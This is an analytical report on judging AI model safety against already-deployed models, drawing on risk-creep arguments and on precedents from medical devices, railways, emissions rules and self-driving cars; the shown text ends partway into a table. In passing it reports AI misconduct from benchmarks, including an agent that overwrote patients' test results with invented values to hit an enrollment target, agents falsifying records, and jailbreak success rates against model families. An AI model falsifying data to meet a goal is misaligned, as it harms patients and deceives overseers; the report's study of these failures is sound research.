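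A developer can release a model in stages, which gives it time to discover that its comparison with competitors' models was wrong while it can still change its decision. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Once a model's weights are public, the model becomes part of the baseline for every other company. A closed competitor with weak safeguards can strengthen them, which removes the reason for others to lower theirs. Nobody can strengthen the safeguards on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A single careless release could therefore give other companies a lasting argument for weaker protection against misuse, although the argument is weaker if some attackers can't afford to run the model.

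## Do thresholds taken from deployed models preserve their faults?

A rule of "no worse than the models in use" lets a developer keep an old fault but doesn't prevent them from fixing it. Faults could survive or add up under such a rule in several ways. Researchers have measured some of these in AI models, while others are still supported mostly by argument.

### Trends over several generations

The most direct evidence comes from giving successive models the same test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports how often 72 models broke the rules in the role of controlling a robot that attends to patients. Newer models generally did so less often. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean every model had a lower rate than all earlier ones. The rate fell consistently among Claude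 and GPT models, but less clearly among Gemini and Qwen models.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested whether 32 models from seven families write secure code. They gave each model 100 attempts at each of 119 programming tasks, and ran every program to see whether it worked and whether it withstood an attack. The instructions didn't mention security. In every family, the newest of three generations produced more working, secure code than the oldest. But every family still produced some working code that was insecure.

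In an earlier study of three model families, Cannavale and colleagues concluded that models were becoming "smarter, but not safer". The larger study is more encouraging, although Google's newest flagship model did not significantly narrow the gap between working code and secure code when given only one attempt per task.

Results for agents are more mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which breaking a rule would help an agent reach a performance target, and its results now include models from 2026. In one scenario, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model treated the other 25 patients' test results as probable data-entry errors and overwrote them with invented values.

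Li and colleagues also tested the predecessors of nine models. The share of runs with deliberate misconduct fell from predecessor to current model in five families and rose in four. Each current model had at most 80 runs, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemma, Google's family of open models, drew harmful content from Gemma 2 in 19.0% of attempts, from Gemma 3 in 33.7% and from Gemma 4 in 12.3%. Gemma 3 did worst in all three repetitions of the experiment, but three repetitions are too few to establish statistical significance.

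The Gemma test differed between generations because an automated search developed new attacks against each model. This was sensible because attacks that worked against one generation worked against another only 1.4 to 7.9% of the time, so a developer that reused its old attacks would measure a low attack success rate for almost any new model.

Overall, violation rates have fallen, though not reliably. These trends don't show how much thresholds contributed, because none of the researchers compared developers that use deployed baselines with developers that don't. Better training methods or pressure from customers could explain the improvement equally well.

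### Faults that deployed models share

Suppose most of the 2% model's bad answers falsely claim that it checked a source. If every competitor's model makes this claim about as often, a successor that also makes it will look normal against any deployed baseline. The fault survives if the models in the baseline share it and the developer has no other standard for detecting it.

The study of code security found that most models, including recent ones, still wrote programs that allow log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries by submitting text with line breaks that the program fails to remove. Most also wrote programs that allow HTTP response splitting, which gives an attacker control over part of a web server's reply. A developer that compared its new model with others on these two weaknesses would usually find it no worse than most.

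Santos de Moura and colleagues recognised the faults because their benchmark has its own standard. Every task includes a sample solution that works and resists the attack, which shows that a secure answer was possible. A company might measure the same high fault rate in its own tests, but under a relative threshold it would have no reason to act.

Agent misconduct is also widespread. In tests by Li and colleagues, nine of the 12 current models misbehaved in at least a quarter of their runs, with a median rate of about 31%. A new agent that falsified records or broke other rules in 30% of runs would therefore be slightly better than the median model.

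But Claude Opus 4.7 misbehaved in none of its 80 runs. An agent that misbehaves in 30% of its runs fails badly against that baseline. So a comparison with the best deployed model can expose a common fault only once at least one developer has fixed it.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed in none of the 40 scenarios, but with so few, Li and colleagues can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 9% in scenarios of this kind. They also warn that the benchmark can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

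### Faults that nobody tested

A comparison can't detect a change in behaviour that the tests don't measure. For example, OpenAI released its flattering update of GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy. A comparison can also miss a change when a developer tests the right behaviour in too few settings.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares older and newer releases from four model families. Among the GPT models, the success rate of attacks rose by 8% overall. It rose by 18% when prompts combined text with other material such as images, but fell by 4% when they were text only, so a developer that tested only text would have recorded an improvement.

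Averages can also hide a change. In the study of code security, the newest proprietary models wrote more secure code overall than the oldest ones, but made some errors in handling memory and whole numbers that their predecessors had avoided. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore recommend that developers compare each new version with its predecessor on each type of weakness.

The tool used to measure a fault may also miss most instances of it. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an evaluation of code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which an automated scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people who inspected the code by hand found it in 74%. Such a scanner would underestimate the rate in both the old model and the new one.

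An absolute threshold has the same blind spots. A 2% limit on lies doesn't limit flattery, and a poor scanner misses the same weaknesses whichever threshold the company uses. These blind spots are therefore an objection to incomplete testing more than to deployed baselines. Deployment helps reduce them, because users of the old model find faults that its developer never thought to test for, and the developer can then add tests.

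### Risk creep

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) explains how total risk can grow while each new model looks safe. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

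Suppose a certain kind of attack would have a 1% chance of happening each year without modern AI. Each new model raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points, and developers may raise it by up to 0.5 points above the baseline. A post-AI baseline includes the risk added by earlier models, so every new model passes, and after ten releases the chance has tripled to 3%. With a pre-AI baseline, the third model fails because the total increase has reached 0.6 points.

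The Frontier Model Forum, whose own members make these comparisons, warns of the same pattern.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, make a stronger claim. These researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, as companies invest more and release more models each year. Whether growth is exponential depends partly on how a developer states its margin. If each model may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after *n* releases is

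R₀ × 1.1ⁿ

where R₀ is the risk at the start. It is about 2.6 times the original after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty. If each model may instead add a fixed amount equal to 10% of the original risk, the risk doubles after ten releases and triples after twenty. That is still a large increase, but it isn't exponential.

Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with other language models can be valuable, but they also want developers to compare it with what people can do without AI, for instance by searching the internet. They are strictest about open-weight models, which a developer can't recall, and call it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release by the one before it.

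How often a company releases models also matters. If it may add half a percentage point to its violation rate with every release, it can add six points a year by releasing monthly but only half a point by releasing once a year. The AI researcher David Krueger notes in his blog post *marginal risk is bs* that a developer can always reduce its marginal risk by moving at the same speed in smaller steps. A limit on the increase per year would close this loophole, but Krueger had not seen anyone propose one.

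Creep happens only if the increases are real and later improvements don't cancel them. In one small documented example, OpenAI's violation rate on hard cases of sexual content involving minors rose repeatedly. But violation rates fell in most of the trends above, so creep is not the usual pattern for misconduct.

Creep is more plausible for dangerous abilities, which tend to grow with each generation even when a model's conduct improves. Nobody seems to have measured whether total risk has grown this way. Ziosi and colleagues fear that with shifting baselines it could rise undetected, while each comparison adds to a false sense of safety. They also find that developers' policies usually judge each risk separately and seldom explain how to combine them. The lack of a measured increase is therefore weak evidence that total risk hasn't grown.

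### Krueger's objection and the replies

Krueger objects to marginal risk itself as well as to the way it accumulates. He imagines a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses and has such poor security that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month. Its staff then learn that another laboratory is equally careless. Krueger thinks this obviously doesn't make their own conduct acceptable.

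He grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a reasonable excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone who puts everybody's life at risk. He also considers the reasoning uncooperative, because developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks.

Krueger also roughly calculates that the marginal risk from each leading developer should be between a tenth and a third of the total, since there are only three to ten of them, depending on how one counts. He argues that if the total is a chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is probably unacceptable.

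One of the comments on the post disputes this calculation. It supposes that three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Whichever developer gets there first decides the outcome, and there is only a 10% chance that it has made its system safe enough. With *n* such developers, the chance of catastrophe is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

The comment works out the figures for two and three developers, and the same formula gives the others in the table.

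| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 89.9% | 0.6 points |

The third developer adds only 2.9 points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger conceded that his estimate had been too simple and said it works better when the risks are small. For example, if three developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, each would add almost exactly a third of the total.

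The corrected calculation still strengthens his case against marginal risk as a rule for a whole industry. Each of the three developers could truthfully claim that its withdrawal would reduce the risk by only 2.9 points. These marginal risks add up to less than nine points, but if all three developers withdrew together, the entire 89-point risk would disappear. The person who made the calculation agreed that marginal risk leaves out the possibility that developers could coordinate.

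The probabilities in this example are invented, and the result depends on them. Krueger also noted that the developers' risks are probably correlated because they all use similar technology. If that technology were unsafe, several developers might fail together, and the marginal risk from each would again be small compared with the total.

According to another comment, nobody justifies building advanced AI by pointing to its small marginal risk; people build it because they believe their own involvement improves the chances of a good future. Krueger replied that he was criticising the use of marginal risk as an institutional standard, regardless of individual developers' motives. Several companies' safety policies do use it that way, though mainly to decide on safeguards rather than to justify building AI.

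His comparison to a virus laboratory works well for accidents, because a second careless laboratory adds a second source of accidents. It works less well for misuse, because an attacker refused by one company may get the same help elsewhere.

### The least careful developer

When developers compare themselves with competitors, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them. Williams and colleagues describe how safety could decline suddenly if one company abandoned a safety norm and others lowered their safeguards to avoid a competitive disadvantage. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had a higher passenger death rate.

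The decline could also start without anyone acting recklessly. Williams and colleagues note that Meta considers a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. It may therefore accept weaker safeguards on a model it considers especially useful. A competitor that compares only risks could then cite Meta's model to justify weakening its own safeguards, even if its own model lacks those benefits.

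*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take into account risks they merely expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

A race to the bottom requires companies to choose a weak competitor as their baseline and be willing to lower their safeguards towards its level. A company that compares its model with the best one available, or that must match its own previous model, cannot use the baseline to justify this. Several policies do permit comparisons with weaker competitors, so a race to the bottom is plausible, but no company has announced that it lowered a safeguard for this reason.

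OpenAI's policy also partly limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, because they must stay more protective than the competitor's. This prevents OpenAI from becoming the new least careful developer. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards a long way if the competitor's were very weak, and further if the competitor relaxed them again.

Raman and colleagues argue that comparing a new model with every other available model is inappropriate, because widely distributed models without sufficient safeguards already exist. In their view, a developer free to choose any of these as its baseline could justify almost anything.

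### Growing use

An unchanged violation rate harms more people when more people use the model. The expected harm in a given period is

harm = number of conversations × violation rate × average harm per violation

To keep total harm constant when use doubles, a developer has to halve either the violation rate or the average harm. If use of the company's 2% model doubled every year for three years, the rate would have to fall to 0.25%. A successor with a 1.9% rate would barely slow the growth in harm.

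Regulators in other fields already consider exposure. Raman and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration considers how many patients are exposed to a medical device, how likely it is to malfunction, and how likely a malfunction is to harm someone. They also cite the EU's AI Act for the idea that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its abilities.

Unlike creep, this mechanism follows from multiplication, so no experiment is needed to establish it. We do need evidence about where the additional conversations come from. The number of bad answers falls if people switch to the successor from a competitor with a violation rate of 4%, but it may rise if they previously asked a doctor or nobody. More use also brings more benefits, which could justify some additional harm to users, but harm to people who never chose to use the model is harder to justify.

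Relative margins make the problem worse for common faults, because they allow the largest increases where the deployed model already fails most often. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since the same percentage rise means many more additional deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. Suppose a company allows every violation rate to rise by 5% of its old value. A fault with a rate of 2% could then rise to 2.1%, adding 1,000 bad answers per million, while a fault with a rate of 0.01% could add only five.

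### A published rate may come to look approved

A company may publish its model's 2% violation rate only as a description. Reviewers may later treat 2% as normal, and someone who wants 1% may have to explain why. The fault would then persist because people no longer saw it as a fault.

Chen and colleagues come close to describing this when they mention long-standing systems "deemed safe by convention", but they don't measure how such conventions arise. There seems to be no published study of whether the effect occurs with AI models. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking reviewers to judge a model with a rate of 1.9% and telling only half of them that its predecessor had a rate of 2%. If the reviewers who were told this approved the model more often, the old rate would have influenced their judgement of what is acceptable.

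Publication can also have the opposite effect, because outsiders can criticise a rate only if they know it. Until someone tests the idea, it justifies clearly labelling a published rate as a measurement, but not keeping the rate secret.

### The case for comparing models anyway

A no-regression rule, which forbids a new model to do worse than the old one, prevents some failures that a fixed limit allows. Suppose a company sets a fixed limit of 5% on violations and its current model has a violation rate of 1%. A successor at 4% would meet the limit despite misbehaving four times as often, but the no-regression rule would block it.

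Regressions are common enough for this to matter. In tests by Li and colleagues, the newer model would have failed a strict rule in four of nine families. They list such checks between versions as one possible use of their benchmark.

The rule can also become stricter without anyone negotiating a new limit. If a successor reduces the rate from 2% to 1.5%, the next model has to match 1.5%. This works only if developers keep the best result as the baseline. If the following model passes at 1.8%, because of chance or a generous margin, and becomes the new baseline, developers lose more than half of the improvement. Someone must also replace the baseline when better models appear, which MLCommons had apparently not done when it graded Phi 4.

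Comparing each model only with its own predecessor can fail a model from a less harmful family and pass one from a more harmful family. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* reports that the attack success rate rose by 10% between releases for Claude models and fell by 7% for Mistral's Pixtral models. A strict no-regression rule would have failed the newer Claude release and passed the newer Pixtral one, even though Claude's responses had the lowest expected harmfulness of the four model families in the study and Pixtral's had the highest. The rule is strictest for developers whose earlier models did well, which gives them a reason to avoid setting too good a record.

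The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may be unable to sustain a fixed standard if others proceed with less strict safeguards and no industry-wide standard exists. In the attack example, the third developer would have to hold back a model that adds 0.2 percentage points while two competitors continue to sell theirs. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped commitments that it thought made sense only if other companies matched them. This shows that competition does put pressure on fixed standards, although the Forum's members also have a commercial interest in flexible rules.

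As one possible compromise, the Forum suggests that developers promise to be at least as strict as the rest of the industry currently is, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check. This would discourage a company from having weaker safeguards than its competitors, but it wouldn't prevent the whole industry from accepting a common fault or lowering its standards together.

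Alaga and Chen instead recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could also report its results against both baselines. The third developer in the example would then report an increase of 0.2 points over the models already available and 0.6 points over a world without modern AI. Withholding its model would prevent only the 0.2-point increase, so the other two developers would have to act to reduce the rest.

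## What happened in other fields that judged new products by existing ones?

AI developers have compared new models with deployed ones for only a few years, too short a time to see the long-term effects. Regulators of medical devices, railways and factories have longer experience of judging new products by existing ones, and Britain recently had to choose a rule of this kind for driverless cars. Some of these rules allowed old faults to persist in new products for decades, while others led whole industries to improve.

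### Medical devices

In the United States, most medical devices reach the market because they resemble an earlier one. The manufacturer names a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and tries to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a draft guide from the Food and Drug Administration, explains that both devices must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technology, or the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

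The 510(k) route is named after a section of the law. More than 3,000 devices a year use it, according to *Studies linking recalled 510(k) devices to problematic predicate products are 'warning shot'* (Schmitt, 2023). Congress intended high-risk devices to take a stricter route, premarket approval, which requires clinical data.

Congress set up this system in 1976. Any device on sale before 28 May of that year could serve as a predicate, as could any device the FDA later cleared. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a committee review requested by the FDA, found that nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of the individual devices on sale before 1976, from which all later predicates descend.

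The ASR XL was an artificial hip made by DePuy, with a metal ball that moved in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes the researchers' finding that the line ended in three metal hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had long since discontinued all three because patients needed repeat surgery far more often than with other hips.

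DePuy's ASR XL hip implant had the same problem. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients who received it needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. The company recalled it worldwide that year.

The rule allowed this partly because a failed product could remain a valid predicate. The FDA may not accept a predicate that it has removed from the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. But if the manufacturer withdraws a device voluntarily, other companies can still cite it. The equivalent in AI would be a company defending its new model by comparing it with one it had withdrawn for lying to users.

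DePuy also relied on what Ardaugh and colleagues call a "split predicate". The ASR XL combined three features that had each appeared in an earlier device, but no earlier device had all three.

The ASR XL should arguably never have used the 510(k) route. The FDA classed metal-on-metal hips as high-risk, but the law let some high-risk devices use 510(k) until the FDA either reclassified them or required premarket approval. Congress told the FDA in 1990 to draw up a schedule for finishing this work. At the end of 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still use 510(k). The FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips in 2016.

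### Predicate creep

Even if no earlier device in the chain failed, many small changes can produce a device quite unlike the original, although each version was judged equivalent to the one before. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) describe this in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*. It is close to biocreep in drug trials, except that the product's design drifts as well as its performance.

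The researchers traced the network of earlier devices behind the FDA's 2009 clearance of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot. The network contained 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including simple keyhole-surgery tools, instruments that freeze tissue and a device classed as an operating table. The researchers argue that a manufacturer can create a new kind of machine by combining familiar parts, without the independent testing it might seem to need. They don't claim that this made the robot unsafe.

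Many later products can trace back to an early one with weak evidence behind it. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. The researchers found no public clinical data for any of the 11. One of them, on sale before 1976, had 183 descendants.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k) could not become a test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. It also doubted that the FDA's comparisons stopped many products. About 15% of the submissions it considered from 2005 to 2007 involved new technology. One might expect these to have the most difficulty, but the FDA found 99.5% of them equivalent.

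But the committee saw no public-health crisis. It thought that decades of use in hospitals gave some confidence in the older devices. It said the available information could not show whether the devices on sale were safe, but it did not suggest that any were unsafe. It recommended replacing 510(k) with a system that checked safety before and after release, though it accepted that comparisons with other devices might still be part of the evidence. Congress has not made this change.

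### What recalls show

Recalls can help show whether faults pass from a predicate to its descendants. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) identified the predicates of 127 devices that had Class I recalls, which the FDA reserves for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. Of these devices, 56 (44.1%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. A device whose predicate had a Class I recall was 6.4 times as likely as a matched device to have one later (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

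This strong association doesn't prove that devices inherited their predicates' faults. Some kinds of device fail more often, whatever predicate the manufacturer chooses. For example, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6.2% of plastic surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 were recalled, compared with 11.4% of other 510(k) devices. Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, also told Schmitt that manufacturers often correct the fault behind a recall, and that a predicate may be recalled after the new device is cleared.

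A second study, published on the same day as Kadakia's, suggests a weaker link. It covered 35,176 devices and included less serious recalls. About 11% of the devices had a recall, but only 6.1% of those had cited a recalled predicate, compared with 44.1% in Kadakia's study. The studies counted different kinds of recall, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

Recalls also don't show whether the stricter route works better. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), but most devices do. Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall, probably because more dangerous products need that approval, such as those that keep a patient's heart beating.

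### The FDA's attempt to improve the choice of predicates

In 2018 the FDA began encouraging manufacturers to use more modern predicates. It considered publishing a list of devices cleared on the basis of older predicates, starting with those more than ten years old. It later decided that age was a poor guide. An old implant may have a long record of safe use, while a recent software product is more likely to have up-to-date security.

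The draft guide of 2023 instead recommends four qualities in a predicate:

- The FDA cleared it on the basis of well-established test methods.
- It meets or exceeds the expected level of safety and performance.
- It has no unresolved safety problem connected with its design or use.
- It has had no recall connected with its design.

These recommendations would have excluded the ancestors of the ASR XL. However, they are not binding, and the FDA has been slow to finish them. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes the guidance only on its "Under Construction" list, which is for documents the agency means to develop when it has the resources.

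AI developers have some advantages over hip makers, but also a disadvantage. They can run an old and a new model on the same thousand conversations, whereas DePuy obtained clearance for the ASR XL without studying it in patients. They can also withdraw a faulty model from their own servers within days, while a surgeon has to operate to remove a faulty hip. Open-weight models are harder to withdraw because other people have copies. Hip surgeons, however, had registries that counted how many patients needed another operation, and nobody seems to keep a comparable record of what happens to people who act on a chatbot's answers.

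### Railways and the meaning of "overall"

French transport law likewise requires a new railway or metro to be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. Engineers call this principle GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one of several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

French law uses the nearly identical phrase *globalement au moins équivalent*, or GAME. STRMTG, the state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, explains in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) that a 2003 decree first imposed the duty on urban systems such as metros and trams, and that a 2017 decree now contains it. The principle has since spread to driverless road vehicles that carry passengers, for which STRMTG published an updated guide, *Principe « GAME » Globalement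 Au Moins Équivalent*, in November 2025.

The word "overall" lets a new system be worse in one respect if it is better in others. Suppose an existing metro line has ten serious injuries a year, and engineers design a driverless line of the same length with barriers along the platforms:

| Cause of injury | Existing line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from the platform | 6 | 1 |
| Doors | 3 | 5 |
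| Collisions | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

The new line passes, although its doors injure more people. This seems sensible, because a rule that forbade an increase in any one type of injury would keep the old line in use and lead to three more injuries a year. Judging the line by its total injuries also lets engineers replace one safety measure with another instead of copying each part of the existing design. The trade-off is harder to defend when the extra injuries fall on a different group, such as track workers who gain nothing from the platform barriers.

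The result also depends on what the engineers count as the system, which in STRMTG's earlier guide can mean a complete transport network, a subsystem or a single component. If they compared only the doors, the new line would fail. AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether an improvement on one test can offset a decline on another, as with GPT-6 Astra and Sol.

The European Union's common safety method for railways (Regulation 402/2013) restricts the choice of an existing system more tightly than 510(k) does. Engineers may use a system as a reference only if it has proved acceptably safe in use, would still qualify for approval today, and has similar functions and operating conditions to the new one. Under such a rule, DePuy could not have relied on hip implants that surgeons had stopped using because they failed.

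Fatal train accidents in Europe have become much rarer since 1980, but no study seems to separate the effect of GAMAB from the effects of better signalling, brakes and track. We can conclude at most that the rule has not prevented this improvement.

Railway engineers can add up different hazards by counting deaths and serious injuries, whatever the cause. AI developers have no such common unit. A chatbot's faults include false medical advice, insults and leaked personal data, and nobody has agreed how to weigh these faults against one another. A railway also runs on a known route at known speeds, while people keep finding new uses for a chatbot.

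### Toxic emissions and the best 12%

The US Clean Air Act also bases standards on existing plants, but only the best of them. Since 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to limit toxic emissions from each industry. Where an industry has at least 30 plants, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. In industries with fewer plants, the EPA uses the best five. A new plant has to match the best-controlled similar plant.

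Suppose a regulator applied this rule to 50 deployed chatbots. If the best six (12%) had violation rates of 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.2%, the limit would be their average, 0.7%. The successor model in the running example, at 1.9%, would fail. The 2% model it was meant to replace would also fail, because the law applies to existing plants as well as new ones. A release test doesn't apply to the old model, which can stay on sale however badly it compares with others.

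The EPA may also choose a different best 12% of plants for each pollutant. Manufacturers objected that this produces a standard no single plant has met, since the plant with the least mercury may not be the one with the least acid gas. A federal appeals court upheld the method in 2016. Choosing separately for each pollutant makes the limit stricter, whereas AILuminate's reference is more lenient because it combines the worse scores.

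A standard based on the best plants can still leave people nearby in danger, so Congress added a second stage. Within eight years of setting the first standard, the EPA must assess the remaining health risk and tighten the limits if they don't protect the public with "an ample margin of safety". Under a policy from 1989, the EPA generally regards a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 100 in a million for the most exposed person as acceptable. It then considers whether further reductions would be worth their cost.

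In most of its reviews, the EPA judged the remaining risk acceptable. In 2006, it estimated that the highest individual risk from a large group of chemical plants was 100 in a million, and left the standard unchanged. It also made no change that year for factories that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide gas.

Both decisions later proved too optimistic. In 2016 EPA scientists concluded that ethylene oxide causes cancer at much lower doses than they had thought. When the agency reassessed these industries, it estimated the highest individual risk at 2,000 in a million for the chemical plants and 6,000 in a million for the sterilisers, or 20 and 60 times the usual limit. The agency tightened both standards in 2024. In July 2025 President Trump exempted some of the plants from the new requirements for two years.

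Comparing plants could not have revealed this problem, because the whole industry used the same gas and nobody knew how dangerous it was. The EPA found it only by estimating the harm. Comparing AI models would likewise miss a fault they all share, so finding one requires estimating the harm.

Even so, the EPA estimated that US emissions of air toxics fell by 74% between 1990 and 2017, although this figure includes emissions from vehicles, which other rules cover.

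The Clean Air Act's approach would be hard to copy for advanced AI. An inspector can measure the same chemical in the same unit at every chimney, but a model's violation rate depends on the prompts and the grader. There are also few developers. In a benchmark of eight systems, like the one MLCommons used for jailbreaks, the best-performing 12% is less than one system, so the standard would depend on a single company's model.

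### Careful drivers and average drivers

Human performance can also serve as a baseline, as it did in Britain's law on self-driving vehicles. While the law was being prepared, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on several ways to compare a vehicle with a human driver, including requiring the vehicle to be safer than the average driver. Parliament chose a stricter comparison in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

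The average is a weak standard because it includes people who drive while drunk, tired or distracted. Suppose careful drivers do 90% of all driving and have one crash per million miles, while the remaining drivers have eleven. The average is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 crashes per million miles

A vehicle with 1.9 crashes per million miles would be slightly safer than average, just as the 1.9% model is slightly better than its predecessor. But it would crash almost twice as often as a careful driver, so careful drivers would increase their risk by switching to it.

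Replacing drunk drivers with this vehicle would still save lives, and a ban would prevent that. Parliament partly addressed this by adding another aim, that road safety in Great Britain should be better with self-driving vehicles than without them. The driver standard covers each vehicle's conduct, while the added aim covers the total effect on road safety, which can change if people travel more or give up safer forms of transport.

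It is too early to judge the results, because in 2025 the government planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. But the legal idea of a careful driver is much older. Since the early 1990s, British criminal law has defined dangerous driving as driving far below what one would expect of "a competent and careful driver", so courts have had decades to work out what the phrase means in particular situations.

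There is no such body of decisions about a careful and competent chatbot, but when a model does a professional's work, developers could borrow that profession's standards. The FDA has raised a version of this idea for medical devices that use generative AI (AI that produces text or images). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper from August, which proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train. A device would first take standard tests, then show in real or simulated clinical work that it performs as intended. The discussion paper invites comment and does not set policy.

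The standard to borrow is less clear for general conversation. A good doctor may be a suitable baseline for medical advice, but no profession answers millions of strangers on every subject. A model can also fail in ways that a competent person almost never would, such as inventing a source, and a standard drawn from human conduct may be little help in setting an acceptable rate for such failures.

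### Reading acceptable risk from the past

The general argument for using existing risks as a guide comes from the engineer Chauncey Starr. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he proposed measuring how much risk society accepts by looking at the risks it already bears. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as flying, driving and hunting, and compared them with each activity's benefits, measured by what people spent on it or what it added to their income.

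Starr drew two main conclusions. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living near a power station. And the risk they accepted seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit:

acceptable risk ∝ benefit³

Under this formula, an activity that brings twice the benefit may carry eight times the risk. Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted Starr's data and obtained very different exponents, so the exponent of three is not reliable.

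An advantage of Starr's method is that it uses the choices people make when they have to give up money or convenience for safety, whereas anyone can demand perfect safety in a survey. The method also assumes that society has reached a tolerable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. That is more believable for cars, after decades of accidents, lawsuits and improvements, than for chatbots, which have been in wide use only since late 2022.

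The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to state an acceptable level of risk for each. The participants generally considered current risks too high, and saw little relationship between the activities' current risks and their benefits. But they set higher acceptable levels of risk for activities they judged more beneficial.

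The participants agreed with Starr that greater benefits can justify greater risks, but not that existing risks already reflected this balance. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the participants did not have to pay for the extra safety they wanted. Still, the result shows that a risk can persist for years without the approval of the people exposed to it.

Fischhoff and colleagues explained why in that paper and in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). People may tolerate a risk because they don't know about it, have no safer alternative or lack the power to change it. Using present risks as the standard for new ones treats the arrangements that produced the present risks as right. *Acceptable Risk* calls such methods "bootstrapping" and points out that people accept options, each with some risk and benefits, rather than risks as such.

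Someone who uses the model with a 2% violation rate has therefore chosen it over the available alternatives, which may have the same fault, but has not agreed to that rate. If a competitor offered the same service with a 0.5% rate, many users might switch, which would show that they had never found 2% acceptable in itself.

### What separated the better rules from the worse ones

Fischhoff's objection applies to every rule that starts from existing practice, but the rules used in practice had different results. The rules differ in which existing system they use as the baseline, whether a product approved by comparison can become the baseline for the next one, and whether anyone later checks for harm.

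| Rule | Existing system | Can comparisons form a chain? | Later check on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
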